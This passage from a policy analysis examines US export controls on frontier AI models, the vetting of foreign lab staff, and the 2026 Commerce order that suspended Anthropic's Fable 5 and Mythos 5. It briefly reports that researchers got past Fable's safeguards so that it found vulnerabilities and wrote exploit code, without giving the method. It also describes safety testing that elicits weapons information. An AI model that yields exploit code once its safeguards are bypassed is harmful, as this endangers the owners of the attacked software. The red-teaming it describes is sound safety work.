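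Khawam and Schnabel largely agree. In Just Security they argue that agencies should judge people by their contacts and conduct, except where the law still requires a licence. This is a better test, but it is not fully independent of nationality. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and calls her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, while a colleague from Ohio probably has none. If reviewers treat family ties as a warning sign, they will exclude many of the same people a nationality test would.

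A lab can reduce this problem by asking everyone with the same access the same questions, which also lowers the risk of unlawful discrimination. It can also give more weight to conduct, such as hiding a second job, than to having relatives abroad. Vetting everyone does increase the caseload. In the second imaginary lab, if three in ten staff at each level were foreign persons, vetting only them would reduce the number of closer reviews from 600 to 180, but would leave 420 people with the same access without one.

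Most of the people flagged by even a good review will be innocent, because spies are rare. Suppose one of those 600 employees is passing on secrets, and the review flags 80% of spies and 5% of honest staff. These figures are invented too, since Khawam and Schnabel give no error rates for contacts reviews. The review would probably flag the spy, but it would also flag about 30 honest colleagues. A lab should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask more questions or limit access temporarily, not as grounds for dismissal.

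### How much should be left to the labs

The SL5 Task Force, named after the highest of RAND's security levels, also proposes vetting, monitoring and access controls that become stricter with the sensitivity of the work. RAND's level 5 calls for government clearance or an equivalent process. The US government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, so a lab that wanted to keep foreign researchers on its most secret work would need the equivalent process, and probably the government's help to run it.

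Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to treat the labs' security as a national-security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Khawam and Schnabel would leave employers in charge, with a published federal framework and help for those that want it. Their approach is easier to start, because a lab can write a plan without waiting for a new law. But a lab that vets people less thoroughly saves money and hires faster, while much of the harm from a theft may fall on the rest of the country. NSPM-11 does not change that incentive, because it offers help only to companies that are willing to take it.

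## Licence requirements for foreign staff, and the cost in talent

A lab that voluntarily writes a plan decides which staff to restrict. But the government has twice required licences for frontier models, first through a general rule on model weights in January 2025 and then through an order to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The control on model weights

In its last days the Biden administration issued the first American export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) to any other country. BIS reasoned that every copy sent abroad, even to an ally, adds to the risk of theft.

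The control applied to models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. This threshold could rise, because a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. BIS was trying to avoid controlling models whose equivalents a rival could already download.

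The rule would have had little effect on foreign staff. It exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in a group of favoured countries. The exemption would presumably have covered a Chinese engineer employed by an American lab, though perhaps not a contractor or visiting researcher. Even if the rule had survived, it would have given labs little reason to write a technology control plan for their own employees.

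Two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to judge how far to rely on the announcement. BIS removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, in a rule that mostly concerns chips (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

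Weights therefore have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List today. Unless some other control applies, a lab can let a foreign engineer work with them without a licence, and the EAR do not require it to write a technology control plan for them. But BIS can change this for a single company at very short notice.

### The order to Anthropic

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a named item now needs a licence, without first proposing a rule or inviting comments. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

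Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve an American customer in Paris or a Canadian customer in Seattle. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also covered access by the company's own foreign staff.

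The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the law firm HSF Kramer writes that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations run and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Read literally, the decision let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still required a licence for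 Fable 5, the version designed for the public.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new automated filter that blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. None of its published commitments concerned vetting foreign staff.

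### Why the government acted

That omission makes sense, because the government was mainly worried about what users could do with the model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, they also got it to write code that exploited a vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said the flaw was serious enough to make a cyberweapon work.

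Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Officials may also have had another motive. According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, a single-source report suggested they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

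Hoefer sees two possible tests behind this disagreement. A government could restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. The second is easier to apply, and a government may prefer it because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. BIS chose the narrower test for weights in 2025, when it exempted closed models that were no better than open ones, but it published no test in 2026.

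Kessler told a House committee in July that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department is responsible for the technical assessment of models. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review because such letters do not need it (S&P Global (2026)). An ordinary licence application can go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement on an entire workforce with less outside scrutiny than one engineer's application can receive.

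### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person worldwide.

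The government also had to show that using a model is an export. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and someone who sends Fable a prompt sees only its answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

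The government could argue that a model's answers reveal the model itself, because a developer can send it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares the answers with object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic less if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs copy its models through distillation.

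Another argument is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, as Khawam and Schnabel proposed in 2025. Rozenshtein considers this arguable and thinks the order had at least a plausible legal basis. But the argument would support controls on particular answers more readily than a ban on all use. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

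The legal position of a lab's own staff depends largely on their job. An engineer who handles the weights receives what makes the model work. This is probably a release, even according to Harvard Law Review, which doubts the order's legality. A colleague who only types prompts is in much the same position as a customer.

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June to overturn the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

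BIS's rule of November 2026 restricts remote computing for Chinese companies by requiring licences for the chips in the data centres that serve them. BIS therefore doesn't have to treat each customer's remote use as an export. But it did not renounce the broader theory it had used against Anthropic, so the rule does not settle the matter either.

Officials have since suggested that they would use it again. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A lab should therefore prepare for another sudden order, even though the order's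 legal basis would be open to challenge.

### What a plan would have changed

A technology control plan would not have kept Fable online. Such plans cover staff and visitors, but Anthropic had to sort a vast number of customers by nationality and location within hours, which would have required identity checks on the public. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. This change may make a partial shutdown possible next time.

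A technology control plan would not have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff either. Lutnick's first letter required a licence whatever precautions the company took, for vetted engineers with years of good conduct as well as for new hires.

Applying for licences would hardly have helped. A lab with 300 foreign persons among its 1,000 staff would have had to submit 300 applications, one for each person. At BIS's overall average for 2025, each decision would have taken 62 days, but the whole episode lasted 18 days.

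A plan could have limited the disruption inside the company. An employer can find out which of its staff are foreign persons, and a lab with good access controls could have shut them out while American citizens and permanent residents continued the repair. Rozenshtein warns that a control on staff could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, so a lab could prepare by making sure that each essential safety task has at least one trained person whom the deemed-export rule does not affect.

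A plan might also have helped Anthropic negotiate. Lutnick justified the partial permission of 26 June by saying "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He did not say whether these included controls on staff, but a lab that could show who had access and what they had done with it would have had a stronger case for exempting its employees earlier.

### Chinese nationals and weapons data

Even without a special order, some foreign staff face much higher barriers than others in the few jobs that directly involve controlled information. One such job is testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The table shows how the rules would treat four members of a team doing this testing if the model produced non-public information about making the toxin ricin, which the EAR may control, or about weaponising anthrax, which the ITAR may control.

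| Team member | Making ricin (EAR) | Weaponising anthrax (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen on a work visa | Often no licence needed | Needs State Department authorisation |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa who used to be a Chinese citizen | Often no licence needed | Refusal likely |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Licence needed | Refusal likely |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No restriction | No restriction |

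The EAR treat the Canadians leniently because Canada, unlike China, belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, and it also considers past citizenship.

A lab cannot always tell in advance which set of rules a model's answer will fall under. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel suggest barring Chinese nationals from work designed to elicit information about weapons, but not from models in general. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves some risk. If public models can produce ITAR data, as the Law Reform Institute's test suggested, an engineer with general access could obtain it too. The lab would have to rely on the engineer not to ask for it and on its logs to show any such request.

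### Testing models for bioweapon risks

The same rules can get in the way of making models safer. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, December 2025) argues that the rules discourage thorough testing for bioweapon risks. Testers ask a model to design pathogens or plan laboratory work, try to get around its safeguards, and write up what they find. Few people have the expertise, and many of them are foreign nationals. The prompts, answers and reports could each contain controlled information, as could discussions about how to fix a flaw.

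Labs test models in weeks, whereas a first authorisation can take a month or more. A lab can wait and fall behind its competitors, use only American testers, or risk a penalty for testing without authorisation. It might also quietly test less. Bloomfield and colleagues add that even American testers face legal uncertainty, because the EAR forbid US persons to support the development of biological weapons anywhere. They think it should be lawful to get a model to describe such a weapon in a test, but BIS had not confirmed that it is.

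These obstacles are partly avoidable. Both BIS and the State Department can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people, so a lab that uses the same outside experts for each model could apply once, well before a release. Applying early would not help with an expert it needs at short notice, or with someone the State Department is likely to refuse.

It is unclear how much testing the rules have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a lab that cancelled a test, and they report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed advanced biological abilities in their models between June and August 2025. So the labs were still testing, perhaps with a narrower group of experts. The rules may also encourage some testing, because a developer could be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users.

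OpenAI called export controls a roadblock to safety testing in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025. It asked for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted clear guidance, faster decisions, and a matching exception in each set of export rules. To use the exception, organisations would need approval and screened staff from low-risk countries, and would have to keep records for government audits.

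Neither agency seems to have granted such an exception by July 2026, when Khawam and Schnabel were still advising labs to keep some foreign staff out of these tests. The proposal allows the agencies to limit the exception to low-risk countries, so it would mostly help testers from allied countries, and a Chinese national would probably remain excluded.

### How much talent is at stake

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. According to MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which they also cite, 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

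These figures measure dependence on foreign talent, but not how restrictions would affect it. They also overstate how many people the deemed-export rule affects, because many foreign-born researchers are now citizens or permanent residents and some people with foreign degrees are Americans. Conference authors may also differ from lab staff.

The cost depends mostly on how many jobs a restriction covers. The imaginary lab has 1,000 people, 300 of them foreign persons, and opens its unreleased models to all technical staff. Suppose each foreign person in a restricted job needs a licence and cannot do that work for 62 days.

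| Jobs restricted | Foreign staff affected | Combined time away from the work |
|---|---|---|
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | 9 | 1.5 years |
| The above, plus using or testing unreleased models | 180 | 31 years |
| All jobs, as in the June order | 300 | 51 years |

The staff could do other work in the meantime, but labs release new models every few months, so two months away from the main model is a serious handicap. A refusal would do far more harm than a delay, and refusals would fall mainly on Chinese nationals, who make up a large share of the field.

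Some researchers would leave or never come, but it is hard to say how many. One possible comparison is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated researchers over their ties to China from 2018 to 2022. However, those researchers feared prosecution, whereas a lab employee who needs a licence faces paperwork, usually with the employer's help. Departures after the programme might therefore exaggerate the effect of requiring licences for a few sensitive jobs. They would be a better guide to the effect of a broad ban that researchers saw as an accusation.

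According to Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that US officials had discussed barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. Such a ban would shut out hundreds of honest people at a large lab, but it would not have covered the OpenAI employee arrested in October, who had a green card.

China would be one beneficiary, because its government recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, including leading scientists with no previous ties to the country. A narrow plan makes this recruitment harder, because most foreign staff can keep doing their jobs. But no lab can promise a recruit that this will last. Someone weighing an offer in San Francisco against one in London or Beijing now has to consider that a letter from the Commerce Secretary could cut off their access at short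 notice.
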